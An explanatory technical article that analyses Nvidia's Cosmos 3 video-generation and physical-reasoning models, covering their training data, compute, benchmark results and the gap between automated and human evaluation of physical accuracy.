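To check the captions, Nvidia built a benchmark of images and videos that are hard to describe. It measured precision by splitting each caption into single claims and having a vision-language model check them against the image or video. It measured recall by having a language model count how many facts from a human-compiled list the caption mentioned. Nvidia reports that the structured form "significantly improved recall" and kept precision high, but gives no scores. Structured captions could plausibly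 improve the finished videos too, but Nvidia does not compare a generator trained on them with one trained on prose.

### Pre-training

In pre-training, only the generator's weights change and the reasoner stays frozen. This protects the reasoner's ability to answer questions, which training on noisy video could otherwise damage.

Images make up a fifth of the training and videos the rest. Half of the video batches are at 480p, with a quarter each at 256p and 720p. Clips may be downscaled but never upscaled, so the 720p batches contain only footage with an original resolution of at least 720p. The low-resolution batches let the network process many more clips in the same computing time.

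Training also mixes tasks. In 56 per cent of the training the generator makes a video from text alone, in 16 per cent it continues from a single image, in 8 per cent it continues from the first five frames of a video, and in the remaining 20 per cent it makes an image from text. A figure caption in *Cosmos 3* describes the three video tasks as equally common, which doesn't fit those shares.

During training, the software omits the caption from one example in ten, so the generator learns to make predictions both with and without text. When generating a video, it can make both predictions and exaggerate the difference between them, which makes the video follow the request more closely. This technique, called *classifier-free guidance*, roughly doubles the computation at each step.

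Clips range from 10 to 30 frames per second, so Nvidia states the frame rate in the caption and also adjusts the time positions. The motion score that favoured this combination is biased towards generators whose clips from the same caption move by similar amounts. A generator that makes one busy and one quiet warehouse from the same caption scores lower, even if both are realistic. A developer who wants varied synthetic data might welcome that difference.

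### Matching sound to visible events

The sound in web videos is often unrelated to what is on screen. In a promotional film about a warehouse, a narrator may talk over piano music while the forklift's motor is barely audible. A generator trained only on such clips could learn to associate forklifts with piano music.

Pre-training tolerates this for the sake of variety. About 138.9 million of the clips have a usable soundtrack, and Nvidia kept the narration and music along with everything else. For mid-training it selected and cleaned 18.8 million of them, or roughly one in seven. The promotional film would go through these steps:

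1. One program separates the speech from the other sounds.
2. A second program checks whether the speech matches the lips of a visible face. The narrator is never on screen, so the clip goes into the group without speech.
3. Speech takes up more than 5 per cent of the soundtrack, so Nvidia keeps only the version without the voice.
4. Music takes up at least 10 per cent. A vision-language model looks for a musical instrument in the picture, finds none, and the software removes the music as well.
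5. A detector checks the result, which must contain almost no speech, no music and more than near-silence.
6. A model writes a new description of the remaining sound, so that the caption doesn't mention a narrator who is no longer there.

A clip of a worker speaking to the camera would keep the voice, and its caption would include a transcript. A clip of a pianist would keep the music. The final selection has 12.8 million clips without speech and 6 million with speech that matches a visible face.

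This procedure removes the most common sounds that don't belong to the picture, but it doesn't check that the remaining sounds do, except by testing the timing of speech. For example, the horn of a second forklift behind the camera would stay in, and the generator would train on a sound with no visible source.

Sound takes up few tokens, but training on it could still make the network's video worse. To test this, Nvidia trained two copies of the same pre-trained Nano checkpoint, one with sound and one without, for another 20,000 steps on 128 processors. It then scored only their video on PAIBench-G, the set of prompts about physical scenes.

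| PAIBench-G score | Trained without sound | Trained with sound |
|---|---|---|
| Video from text, overall | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| Video from text, content | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| Video from an image, overall | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Video from an image, content | 85.1 | 85.9 |

The copy with sound did slightly better. Nvidia concludes that sound does no harm to video and may help a little. The result doesn't support a stronger claim, because Nvidia trained each copy only once, and for video from an image the physics score was lower with sound (94.8) than without it (95.1). The test also used the unfiltered sound from pre-training, so it doesn't show whether the elaborate cleaning was worth the effort.

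### Mid-training

After pre-training, the generator can make a convincing street or kitchen, but its training data has included little of the rarer things that Physical AI developers care about, and it can't yet use control videos or actions. Mid-training addresses both problems. Half of it continues the earlier tasks, and the other half is new.

| Training material | Pre-training | Mid-training |
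|---|---|---|
| Images from text | 20% | 10% |
| Video, with or without sound | 80% | 40% |
| Actions | None | 25% |
| Video transfer, general | None | 20% |
| Video transfer, driving | None | 5% |

The ordinary video now comes from a collection of 74.7 million clips. About 46 per cent of it passed a stricter version of the pre-training filters. Another 43.9 per cent shows robots, driving, human activity and hands manipulating objects, and the last 10.1 per cent focuses on things that are hard to generate, such as fast or complex movement. The material includes five datasets that Nvidia made in simulation. Thirty-six per cent of the images are synthetic, and 4 per cent are there to teach the generator to produce legible text.

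Nvidia trained the network on all three action tasks using 61,300 hours of recordings from robots, cars, moving cameras and people wearing cameras. It multiplied the action error by ten in the training loss. Action values lie roughly between −1 and 1 and produce much smaller errors than pictures do, so they would otherwise have little influence on the weights.

Transfer training needs pairs of a control video and a real one. Nvidia made most of these pairs by deriving control videos from 3 million real videos. Simple image processing produced outlines and blurred versions, and other neural networks estimated the depth of each pixel and the boundaries of objects. For driving, Nvidia used 1.1 million recordings from cars with seven cameras, each paired with a rendered map of lanes, traffic lights and boxes around vehicles and pedestrians. The estimated depth maps contain errors, so a simulator's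 exact depth map is a cleaner input than most of those the generator trained on.

Half of the mid-training mixture stays on the old tasks because networks often forget earlier skills when they train on something new. The new half helps when the model is later specialised for action tasks. Nvidia specialised copies of the model from before and after mid-training, with the same data and computing time, and the copies from after mid-training did better.

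A third stage, post-training, produces the specialist models and is much smaller than the first two. For Cosmos3-Super-Image2Video, Nvidia trained Super for another 10,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens, mainly on rebalanced pre-training clips, plus about 20,000 synthetic clips and 1,000 hand-picked videos. Nvidia trained Super-Text2Image for 20,000 steps on selected images, then for 2,000 steps on the best 470,000 images. The robot policies come from a similar stage.

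### Computing time and the 20 trillion tokens

Nvidia trained the generators on its own GB200 data-centre processors.

| Model | Processors | Pre-training tokens | Mid-training tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 1,024 | 31.05 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 33.45 trillion |
| Super | 2,048 | 17.86 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 19.76 trillion |

These totals count every token the network processed, including repeats of the same clip. Actions and control videos appear only in the last 7 per cent of Nano's training and the last 10 per cent of Super's.

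*Cosmos 3* also gives the training speed, from which the cost follows approximately. Nano processed about 20.8 million image and video tokens per processor per hour and Super about 7.6 million. Pre-training would then have taken around 1.5 million processor-hours for Nano and 2.4 million for Super. With the number of processors in the table, that is about 61 days and 48 days of uninterrupted work. (The caption to the speed measurements gives twice as many processors for each model, which would halve the days but not the processor-hours.)

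A good part of this speed came from the order in which the processors received the data. A 720p video can have more than ten times as many tokens as a 256p one. All the processors have to finish a step before any can begin the next, so if some had images and others had long videos, most would sit idle. Nvidia gave every processor the same kind of material at each step, and training ran 54 per cent faster.

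At launch, Nvidia said it had trained the Cosmos 3 family on 20 trillion tokens, including nearly a billion images and 400 million real and synthetic videos, according to Axios. The token count is close to Super's 19.76 trillion but far below Nano's total. The video count is about right, since the pre-training clips and the part of the mid-training collection not drawn from them total roughly 388 million. The image count is high for a collection of under 800 million. Nvidia's press release gives no token count and refers to "billions of samples", although the filtered images and clips for pre-training number only about 1.1 billion.

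Super uses four times as many parameters on each token as Nano, but it trained on about 40 per cent fewer tokens. Where Super is only slightly better than Nano in a test, its shorter training may be the cause, so the result can't show how much a larger network would gain from the same amount of data.

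## Physical reasoning

Nvidia trains the reasoner to answer four kinds of question about a scene: where things are, what will happen next, what an agent should do and whether the motion is physically possible. For example, if a warehouse camera shows a forklift and a worker approaching the same corner from different sides, a safety system needs to know how far the worker is from the corner, whether the two paths will cross and whether the forklift should brake. If the video came from a generator, a developer also wants to know whether the motion is realistic, such as whether the pallet rests on the forks or floats above them.

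Nvidia divides physical reasoning into two categories that date from Cosmos-Reason1, its 2025 vision-language model. Physical common sense covers space, time and basic physics, and embodied reasoning covers the decisions of something with a body, such as a robot arm or a car. Cosmos-CS and Cosmos-ER, two of the benchmarks for Cosmos 3, come from that project.

The training method has since changed. Cosmos-Reason1 was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a paper on a competing driving model. *Cosmos 3* describes only supervised training for the new reasoner, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. Its written reasoning therefore imitates examples, and no training stage rewarded it for reaching a correct result through reasoning.

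### General samples, then specialised ones

Nvidia first trained the reasoner on 22.0 million general samples, starting from Qwen3-VL for Nano and Super. About 18.8 million samples pair an image with text, 1.0 million pair a video with text, and the rest are text alone. Reading text in images makes up 43 per cent of this material, and locating objects with boxes or points makes up another 16.5 per cent.

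The next stage used 2.2 million specialised samples, half of them videos. Training ran for 8,200 steps of 512 examples each, or about 4.2 million examples. Nvidia drew one in five of these from the general set so that the model would not forget its earlier skills. The rest covered each specialised sample about one and a half times on average.

Before both stages, Nvidia removed near-duplicates, about 4 per cent of the general data, and had Gemma-4-31B, a vision-language model from Google, judge the rest. The model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness (whether the image or text supports every statement), completeness and correctness. The filter uses the lowest of the three scores to decide whether to keep an answer. For example, an answer that describes a forklift well but adds a worker who isn't there might score 1 for faithfulness and 5 and 4 for the other two. The filter would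 reject it even though its average is above 3.

Nvidia kept general samples that scored at least 2 on all three scales and specialised samples that scored 5. The first threshold keeps 78 per cent of the data and the second 46 per cent. Strict thresholds removed a particularly large share of the samples in which the model has to find an object from a description. Those labels may have been worse, but the judge, Gemma-4-31B, may also have been unable to check them. In Nvidia's own tests, it scored 45.1 at locating objects in images from fixed cameras, against 72.4 for Qwen3-VL-32B. A judge that struggles to place a box correctly will probably reject some correct boxes. *Cosmos 3* gives no error rate for the judge.

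### Where the labels come from

The most reliable labels come from simulators. A simulator stores the position and size of every object, so software can calculate the answer to "Which pallet is nearest to the forklift?" without human labeling. Other questions concern free space, what is visible from another viewpoint, and which positions a robot could reach. Programs and vision-language models then check the results. For warehouses alone, Nvidia had 873,000 such questions about 93,000 rendered images and used a balanced selection of 80,000. However, the model learns from rendered scenes, which are usually tidier than real ones.

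A car's logs don't record the reason for a manoeuvre, so people wrote reasons for more than 10,000 videos from Nvidia's internal driving logs. Nvidia labelled about 1.1 million others automatically. Software finds the moment when the car's manoeuvre changes, for instance from cruising to braking. A vision-language model then receives the video, the car's path and motion, and the name of the manoeuvre. It writes the decision, the objects that mattered and a short reason, such as "brake, because a pedestrian is stepping out between parked cars".

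The labelling model receives the driver's action and then generates a reason for it. If a driver brakes because a passenger has shouted, the model may wrongly attribute the braking to something on the road, such as a parked van. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* generated reasons in a similar way but added an audit that compares the stated manoeuvre with the recorded path, classifies the causal role of every object mentioned, and rejects reasons that rely on later events. *Cosmos 3* describes no comparable check for its 1.1 million videos.

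For robots, the reasoner learns to write a plan as a series of waypoints on the camera image. In Nvidia's training examples, a Qwen model identified the relevant objects and described how the arm should move, and a smaller model, Molmo-7B, found the objects' coordinates. The path came from MolmoAct, an earlier robotics project, or from tracking the gripper in DROID recordings. The reasoning was therefore produced separately from the path it is supposed to lead to.

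### A robot instruction, step by step

In an example on the *Cosmos 3* project page, a robot must pick up a block from the bottom drawer and put it on the counter. The model is prompted to identify the relevant objects and free spaces first, then give the gripper's path as coordinates, with *x* increasing to the right and *y* downwards.

The model first describes the task in words. It then locates the gripper at (514, 769), the block at (471, 780), the drawer at (400, 760) and the counter at (460, 310). It also lists a forklift, two other vehicles and a second robot, none of which it needs. Finally, it gives five waypoints:

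| Waypoint | Purpose, according to the model |
|---|---|
| (514, 769) | Move the gripper to the block |
| (507, 783) | Grasp the block |
| (500, 471) | Lift it out of the drawer |
| (464, 278) | Move it towards the counter |
| (460, 275) | Place it on the counter |

The path has the right shape. It starts at the drawer, rises about 500 units and ends close to the position the model gave for the counter. The reasoning is less accurate. In it, the model gives (400, 760) as the clear area on the counter, the same position it has just given for the drawer. It also sets the grasp point at (471, 780), but the waypoint for the grasp is 36 units to the right, closer to where the gripper started. Whether the gripper would still close on the block depends on how wide the block is.

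One would expect these mismatches from training data that paired recorded paths with reasons written by another model. A developer evaluating such a plan should check the waypoints directly, because either the prose or the waypoints can be wrong while the other is right. The waypoints alone are not enough to move an arm, because they don't include depth, wrist rotation or gripper commands.

Nvidia warns on the model's page, *cosmos3-nano-reasoner*, that the reasoner can misjudge object states, causes, geometry, the order of events and future outcomes. It also tells users not to treat the output as a safety-certified decision.

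### Results on 48 benchmarks

Nvidia tested the reasoner on 48 benchmarks in four groups and averaged the scores in each group. The table compares Super with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Qwen model that Super started from, and Nvidia's previous reasoner of the same size.

| Group | Benchmarks | Super | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Cosmos-Reason2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 19 | 73.7 | 77.5 | 72.8 | 70.0 |
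| Robotics | 17 | 57.8 | 58.2 | 52.6 | 55.0 |
| Smart infrastructure | 9 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 56.1 | 48.5 |
| Driving | 3 | 79.3 | 47.2 | 40.7 | 72.2 |

In robotics, Super is 5.2 points ahead of Qwen3-VL-32B and 0.4 points behind Gemini. Gemini's lead would be 1.7 points without HealthSurgiBench, Nvidia's own test of understanding operating rooms. Super scores 44.5 on this test and Gemini 24.6, after Nvidia trained its model on 398,000 conversations about robotic surgery. The smaller Edge model scores 62.1, so training matters more than size there. On ERQA, Google's test of reasoning for robots, Gemini scores 65.2 and Super 51.2.

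An outside test supports the gain over Qwen. *Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 470 questions about still images, covering 14 spatial tasks. Nano scored 60.2, close to GPT-5.4 at 61.0 and far above Qwen3-VL-8B, the model Nano started from, at 44.5. The largest gain was in tasks that prepare for action, such as finding where to grasp an object or drawing a path, which are skills that Nvidia's robot plans train. On these tasks, Nano scored 63.2 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 31.4.

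People scored 87.8 on the same questions. Nano trailed them most, by 45.0 to 85.7, in a group of tasks that includes judging relations between objects and imagining a scene from another position. This weakness would matter in the warehouse, where a safety system has to use a camera mounted elsewhere to work out what the forklift driver can see.

The smart infrastructure group tests models on footage from fixed cameras. Eight of its nine scores come from VANTAGE-Bench, which researchers at Nvidia and Clemson University built from 3,346 images and videos of warehouses, roads and public spaces. Super's four-point lead over Gemini comes mostly from one task, locating described objects in an image, on which Super scores 76.2 and Gemini 46.9. Without that task, Super averages 60.9 and Gemini 60.0. Gemini is better at following a single object through a video (72.7 against 62.2) and at pointing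 to the right place (85.6 against 72.9).

The ninth score comes from TAR-Bench, which tests models on questions about accidents and other unusual traffic events. Super scores 48.4 and Gemini 33.6, but Nvidia had trained Super on the matching training set of about 3,600 videos and 44,000 annotations. *From Detection to Understanding* (2026), which presents both sets, describes TAR-Bench as an "in-domain" evaluation. The test has only 80 clips, cut from 17 YouTube videos, according to *Reason or Recite* (2026). In the scoring system that paper describes, open-ended answers earn points for resembling the reference answer in wording and meaning, so a model trained on thousands of answers in the same style has an advantage even if it understands the traffic no better.

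At launch in June 2026, Nvidia said that Super led VANTAGE-Bench among models of about 32 billion parameters, and Nano among those of about 8 billion. By September, *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) had tested 17 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The best scored 55.7 at finding when an event starts and ends, compared with the 51.9 Nvidia reported for Super in June.

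Bhat and colleagues also found that models trained on more physical AI data gained 14 to 26 points at tracking and locating objects, but hardly improved at timing events or describing them in order. They attribute the difference to a shortage of videos with dense time labels. A developer can therefore expect Cosmos 3 to locate a forklift in a video more reliably than it identifies when the forklift hit a shelf.

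### The lead in driving

Super's largest lead is in driving, where it is 32 points ahead of Gemini. The average covers only three benchmarks, two of them Nvidia's own.

| Benchmark | Developer | Super | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL-32B | Cosmos-Reason2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingoQA | Outside Nvidia | 76.8 | 71.2 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| Collision, near-collision or neither | Nvidia | 79.3 | 54.0 | 37.3 | 77.3 |
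| Behaviour at stop signs | Nvidia | 81.6 | 16.3 | 18.4 | 69.4 |

The lead is 5.6 points on LingoQA, a set of open-ended questions about driving videos. Nvidia's two tests account for about 94 per cent of the total difference.

The stop-sign test has five categories: full stop, rolling stop, no stop, irrelevant sign and false sign. *Cosmos 3* says there are ten videos per category, or 50 in all, but the published scores are all multiples of 1/49, so Nvidia probably counted 49. Super would then have got 40 right and Gemini 8. With so few videos, Super's true accuracy could plausibly be from about 69 to 90 per cent. Its lead over Gemini is far too large to be chance, but its lead over Cosmos-Reason2-32B is only six videos, which is weak evidence of progress.

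Familiarity with the task better explains the higher scores of Nvidia's model. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 20 on the stop-sign test and 33 on the collision test, and most general models score close to that. They may fail to recognize what happened, or they may define the categories differently. Whether a close pass counts as a near-collision depends on how the term is defined, and Nvidia had trained its model on its own dashcam collection of such events.

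The small models help to separate the two explanations. Cosmos-Reason2-2B, with only 2 billion parameters, scores 74.3 on the collision test, while Qwen3-VL-2B, which it started from, scores 36.3. It beats Gemini by 20 points although it is much weaker at almost everything else. The skill is evidently narrow and easy to learn from suitable examples. It is useful to a company that wants to search its recordings for near misses, but it doesn't amount to a broad understanding of traffic. (Nvidia recommends four frames per second as input. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 3.5 metres between frames, so a brief contact may not be visible in any of them.)

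*Qwen-Drive-1.0* tested Nano on five public driving benchmarks, where it averaged 53.6. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer general model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 63.5. On LingoQA, the paper replaced the usual scoring model with a stricter one, and Nano scored 65.0 against 70.4 for Qwen3.5-4B. Nvidia had reported 71.4 for Nano with its own set-up.

They chose the tests and built their own model on Qwen3.5-4B, so they have an interest in the outcome, and they didn't test Super. They also suggest a technical cause: Nvidia fine-tuned its models mainly on video, while many of these questions use still pictures, often from several cameras. Still, the result makes it hard to treat Nvidia's 79.3 as evidence of a general lead in driving.

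### Judging whether a motion is possible

A reasoner that recognises impossible motion could filter generated videos, rejecting, for example, a clip in which a box passes through a shelf. Nvidia trained this skill on 3,400 videos from VideoPhy-2, a dataset in which people rated each video from 1 to 5 for how well it obeys physical laws. Nvidia also used people's judgments of its own generated clips as training data.

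On the VideoPhy-2 benchmark, Super scores 47.4, Qwen3-VL-32B 36.8 and Gemini 28.7. The gap is larger for the smallest models, with Edge at 40.3 and Qwen3-VL-2B at 7.9. Some of Cosmos 3's lead comes from learning how the raters use the scale. A model may detect that a ball bounces too high and still give a 3 where people gave a 2. Gemini's result fits this explanation, since it has the highest general average but scores below Qwen3-VL-32B here.

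MVPBench gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't use this scale. It pairs almost identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers, so a model can't succeed by guessing from the setting. Super scores 70.3, Gemini 59.4 and Qwen3-VL-32B 58.6. The improvement in noticing physical details therefore appears to be real.

Cosmos 3 trails other models on CausalVQA, where the questions concern why something happened or what would follow. Super scores 77.0, four points below Qwen3-VL-32B and 15 below Gemini. Edge scores 37.0, compared with 57.0 for Qwen3-VL-2B. This weakness matters because Nvidia advertises Cosmos 3 as a model that anticipates events.

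A score of 47.4 is also low for an automatic inspector. A developer could use the reasoner to flag suspicious clips for people to check first, but shouldn't let it approve training data on its own. The generator started as a copy of the reasoner's weights, so the two may miss the same errors, a possibility *Cosmos 3* doesn't test.

### What specialisation cost

Super's general average is 0.9 points above that of Qwen3-VL-32B, but Super scores lower on 10 of the 19 benchmarks and the same on one. The gain comes from VideoPhy-2 and MVPBench, without which Super would be 0.3 points behind. The next table shows some of the largest changes in the general and robotics groups.

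| Benchmark | Main skill | Qwen3-VL-32B | Super | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | Finding free space for an object | 56.0 | 71.0 | +15.0 |
| BlinkDepth | Judging which point is nearer | 82.3 | 91.9 | +9.6 |
| LogicVista | Visual logic | 47.9 | 55.9 | +8.0 |
| HallusionBench | Resisting false impressions | 52.8 | 49.0 | −3.8 |
| CountBenchQA | Counting objects | 93.6 | 89.1 | −4.5 |
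| DocVQA | Reading documents | 96.0 | 90.4 | −5.6 |
| MMSIVideoBench | Spatial relations across a video | 33.8 | 26.1 | −7.7 |
| RynnBrain-Object | Objects in robot scenes | 57.0 | 48.3 | −8.7 |

The loss on DocVQA may not matter much, since a warehouse camera doesn't need to read contracts, but it is surprising because much of the general training consisted of reading text. One possible cause is that Nvidia limited each sample to 2,048 image tokens to keep the model fast. At 32 by 32 pixels per token, that allows about 2.1 million pixels, which can leave the small print on a scanned page blurred.

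The losses are more serious in counting objects, following spatial relations through a video and answering questions about objects in robot scenes, because these tasks are part of the work Nvidia designed the model for. For example, a system that checks whether all twelve pallets have arrived needs to count them. The losses don't show in the robotics average because large gains on other benchmarks outweigh them.

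Specialised training may also have made the model worse at following instructions about format. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports that Nano produced no valid answers on RefSpatial, a benchmark on which Nvidia reports a score of 53.1. On questions about driving decisions in Chinese cities, which had to be answered in Chinese, Nano scored 2.0, while the older Cosmos-Reason2-8B scored 56.0. Poor judgement of traffic is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

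The prompts and settings may have suited Nano badly. In Nvidia's own test of instruction following, IFBench, Super loses nothing relative to Qwen3-VL-32B (both score 37.0), but Nano drops to 28.5, against 32.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Software that has to read coordinates or a decision from the reply can't use an answer in the wrong format, so the exact prompt needs testing first.

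## Generated video and its physical accuracy

At launch, Nvidia claimed "state-of-the-art physics accuracy" for Cosmos 3. A generated clip of a forklift knocking a box off a shelf can look convincing because the paint, shadows and dust are right, even if the box falls too slowly. Most tests of generated video combine appearance and physical accuracy in a single score.

### From one sentence to a clip

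In prompt upsampling, the reasoner or another language model expands a short prompt, such as "the forklift hits the shelf and a box falls", into a structured description. For the general models, the upsampler has to fill in a template with a timeline in minutes and seconds, copy the duration, frame rate and resolution exactly, and keep the objects and actions the user named.

In the forklift example, the timeline might have a fork strike the shelf at 0:02 and the box land at 0:03. The language model therefore determines what moves, in what order and roughly when, and the generator determines the rest of the physics. A box falls three metres in about 0.8 seconds, so a timeline in whole seconds can't specify the fall itself.

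Cosmos3-Super-Image2Video, the model specialized for generating video from a starting image, uses a different template. Claude Opus 4.7 looks at the image and writes a paragraph of five to eight sentences, following a long list of rules. The paragraph must describe causes before effects, so a person has to walk to the water's edge before a reflection appears. It must also say how each new object enters the picture and whether a hand is the left or right one. It may not call one person "they", because the generator might then draw several people. This last rule responds to a known failure, and some of the others probably do too.

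### Guidance and the 50 steps

The generator then removes the noise in 50 steps. For classifier-free guidance, it compares the prediction based on the description with one based on a *negative prompt*, a description of a bad video, instead of one made without text. In its standard form, with $w$ as the strength of the guidance, the calculation is:

$$v = v_{\text{negative}} + w\,(v_{\text{description}} - v_{\text{negative}})$$

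Nano and Super use a guidance strength of 6 for video. If the negative prompt gives a value of 1.0 and the description gives 1.2, the generator uses 1.0 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2. At a strength of 1, it would use 1.2, and the negative prompt would have no effect. Strong guidance usually makes videos generated from the same prompt more alike, which is a drawback for developers who want varied training data.

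The negative prompt for Nano and Super describes waxy skin, extra fingers, limbs that jump between positions and shadows that point in contradictory directions. Most of it concerns appearance and smoothness. For Image2Video, Claude adapts a shorter default text to each request, for example by deleting "flickering" if the scene should include a flickering light.

The generator takes more of its steps at high noise levels than at low ones. Nano and Super use a shift of 10, the value from mid-training at 720p. If the steps are evenly spaced before the shift, 25 of the 50 fall above a noise level of 0.91, where the generator settles the layout and the course of the movement, and only about five fall below about 0.5. Image2Video uses a shift of 5, which leaves more steps for detail.

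Image2Video generates a clip in 50 steps, with two predictions at each step, so one clip requires 100 passes through the generator. This takes about 55 seconds on eight Nvidia H200 processors, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *Cosmos3 Super Image2Video*.

Nvidia chose the negative prompts and sampling settings by comparing variants on the same automated benchmarks that *Cosmos 3* reports results on. This is a reason to discount small leads over other companies' models, which may not have been tuned the same way.

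### How long and how sharp

The table converts the frame limits from training into the longest possible widescreen clips.

| Resolution | Size in pixels | Most frames | At 10 per second | At 24 per second | At 30 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256p | 320 × 192 | 400 | 40.0 s | 16.7 s | 13.3 s |
| 480p | 832 × 480 | 400 | 40.0 s | 16.7 s | 13.3 s |
| 720p | 1280 × 720 | 300 | 30.0 s | 12.5 s | 10.0 s |

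Lowering the frame rate lets the same number of frames cover a longer video, but leaves fewer frames for fast events. At 10 frames per second, the box's fall takes up only eight frames.

A developer can make a longer video by giving the generator the last five frames of one clip as the start of the next. Any error in those frames, such as a box that has changed size, then carries over into the next clip. Nvidia ran its main video tests on clips of 189 frames or fewer, so the scores are weak evidence about a 17-second clip and no evidence about a chain of clips.

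### Training for image-to-video

Nvidia post-trained Super for a narrower task to create Image2Video. Every training video began from a given first frame, and the target was 480p and 189 frames, or about eight seconds. Nvidia chose this format to balance speed with a clip long enough for something to happen.

Nvidia chose the training clips with an automated workflow that looked for subjects the model handled badly and retrieved matching examples from the pre-training collection. If the model often got pouring water wrong, for instance, the workflow could fetch more clips of pouring. Another 20 per cent of the training used still images, to preserve the model's ability to match words to what they refer to. Nvidia also cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, to a tenth of its earlier value.

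*Cosmos 3* reports a public vote on the specialist model, Image2Video, but gives physics results only for the general models. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether Image2Video's movements are more or less accurate than Super's.

### Why automated scores bunch together

Nvidia generated five 720p videos for each prompt in PAIBench-G, the prompt set from its training experiments. A vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about each video, such as whether the requested objects and events appear, and these answers determine the content score. The overall score is the mean of the content and visual quality scores.

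RBench covers only robots and has 650 image-text pairs. It scores whether the robot completes the task plausibly, and whether it keeps its shape and moves smoothly. Nvidia generated one video for each pair.

| Model | PAIBench-G from text: content | Visual quality | Overall | PAIBench-G from an image: overall | RBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 86.8 | 73.1 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 58.1 |
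| Cosmos 3 Nano | 85.8 | 73.0 | 79.4 | 82.7 | 58.4 |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 85.2 | 72.9 | 79.1 | 82.6 | 56.3 |
| Wan 2.6 (Alibaba) | 85.2 | 72.0 | 78.6 | 81.9 | 60.7 |
| Wan2.2-A14B (Alibaba, open) | 83.2 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 81.3 | 50.7 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro (ByteDance) | 82.1 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 58.4 |
| Cosmos Predict 2.5, 2B | 79.9 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 |

Super leads PAIBench-G, but its lead over Veo is 0.9 points when generating from text and 0.2 when generating from an image. Visual quality scores barely differ between models, and the older Predict 2.5 has the highest. The small generator that Nvidia trained briefly to compare reasoners scored 73.0 on visual quality, the same as the finished Nano, although its content score was ten points lower. In Nvidia's experiments, smoothness, one component of visual quality, was 99.4 or 99.5 out of 100 for every version tested. Smooth motion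 can still be physically wrong, as when a box falls too slowly.

Half of the overall score is therefore almost constant, so any difference in the content score is halved in the overall score. The content score is also close to its limit on some prompts. A Nano checkpoint from before mid-training scored 94.6 on the 107 physics prompts. A judge that answers yes to "Does the box fall?" will give full marks whether the fall takes one second or three.

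The choice of judge can also affect the scores. Nvidia could not reproduce the scores on the public PAIBench-G leaderboard, and it used a different vision-language model as the judge in its own comparison. It reports that Super and Nano rank first and second with either judge.

The models' scores differ more on RBench, where the gain of about 12 points over Predict 2.5 suggests that the robot footage in training helped. Wan 2.6 still scores higher than either Cosmos model, and Super does no better than Nano despite its much larger network.

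### What people catch

For Cosmos HUE, Nvidia took 100 of the PAIBench-G prompts and had each model make five videos per prompt, for a total of 500 per model. GPT-5.2 wrote up to 20 of the single-fact questions for each prompt, phrased so that "yes" is always the good answer. Reviewers then watched videos from the leading models and added questions about failures that GPT-5.2's questions had missed. Two people answered every question independently, and a third decided when they disagreed.

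The score is the share of questions answered "yes", and "unclear" counts as "no". For example, if the prompt asks for a car to turn right and the car drives straight, nobody can judge whether it turned in a smooth arc, so the model gets no credit for that question.

Human World Bench tests a harder kind of scene, in which a head-mounted camera films the wearer's hands doing a task. Each of its 180 samples consists of a starting image and an instruction for the generator. People judge whether the generated video shows the requested task and, separately, whether it is physically plausible, including the hand's anatomy and its contact with objects. The score is the average of the two pass rates.

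| Model | PAIBench-G from text | Cosmos HUE from text | Cosmos HUE from an image | Human World Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video | – | 93.6 | 94.4 | – |
| Veo 3.1 | 79.1 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 67.8 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 76.9 | 90.0 | 87.6 | – |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 80.0 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 71.9 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 78.0 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 60.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 79.4 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 66.9 |
| Cosmos Predict 2.5, 2B | 76.5 | 81.8 | 82.6 | 32.8 |
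| Wan2.2-5B | 76.3 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 25.4 |

When the models generate video from text, their scores span 10.5 points when people check the facts, but only 3.7 on the automated test, PAIBench-G. Seedance leads the small Wan2.2-5B by 0.6 points on PAIBench-G and by 9.2 in the human evaluation. Super ranks first on PAIBench-G but third in the human evaluation. *Cosmos 3* attributes such differences to rare failures of physics, bodies and meaning that automated judges overlook. A person asked whether the fork touches the shelf before the box moves will look for that moment, but an automated judge may never receive the frame that shows it. Averaging over a whole clip also dilutes a failure that lasts a quarter of a second.

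HUE also sorts its questions into four groups, which come closest to separating accuracy from appearance. The table gives the results for video generated from text.

| Questions about | Super | Veo 3.1 | Real video | Super's distance from real video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the request | 92.4 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 2.6 |
| Physical laws | 85.4 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 5.1 |
| Geometry | 86.6 | 91.0 | 94.1 | 7.5 |
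| Visual integrity | 93.7 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 1.1 |

Super scores about one point below real footage in visual integrity, five points below in physical laws and more than seven below in geometry. With a starting image, the gaps follow the same pattern, at 1.2, 5.7 and 8.1 points. Super's pictures are almost as good as real ones, but its movements and spatial relations are less accurate. Geometry accounts for most of Veo's lead over Super. In driving scenes generated from text, however, Super scores 87.7 to Veo's 85.6, which is consistent with the large amount of driving footage in its training.

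Real video scores only 90.5 out of 100 on physical laws, even though it can't break them. Nvidia attributes the shortfall to prompts that don't quite match their videos and to questions that are too strict or ambiguous. These flaws presumably lower the models' scores too, so comparing the models with real video is more informative than comparing them with a perfect score.

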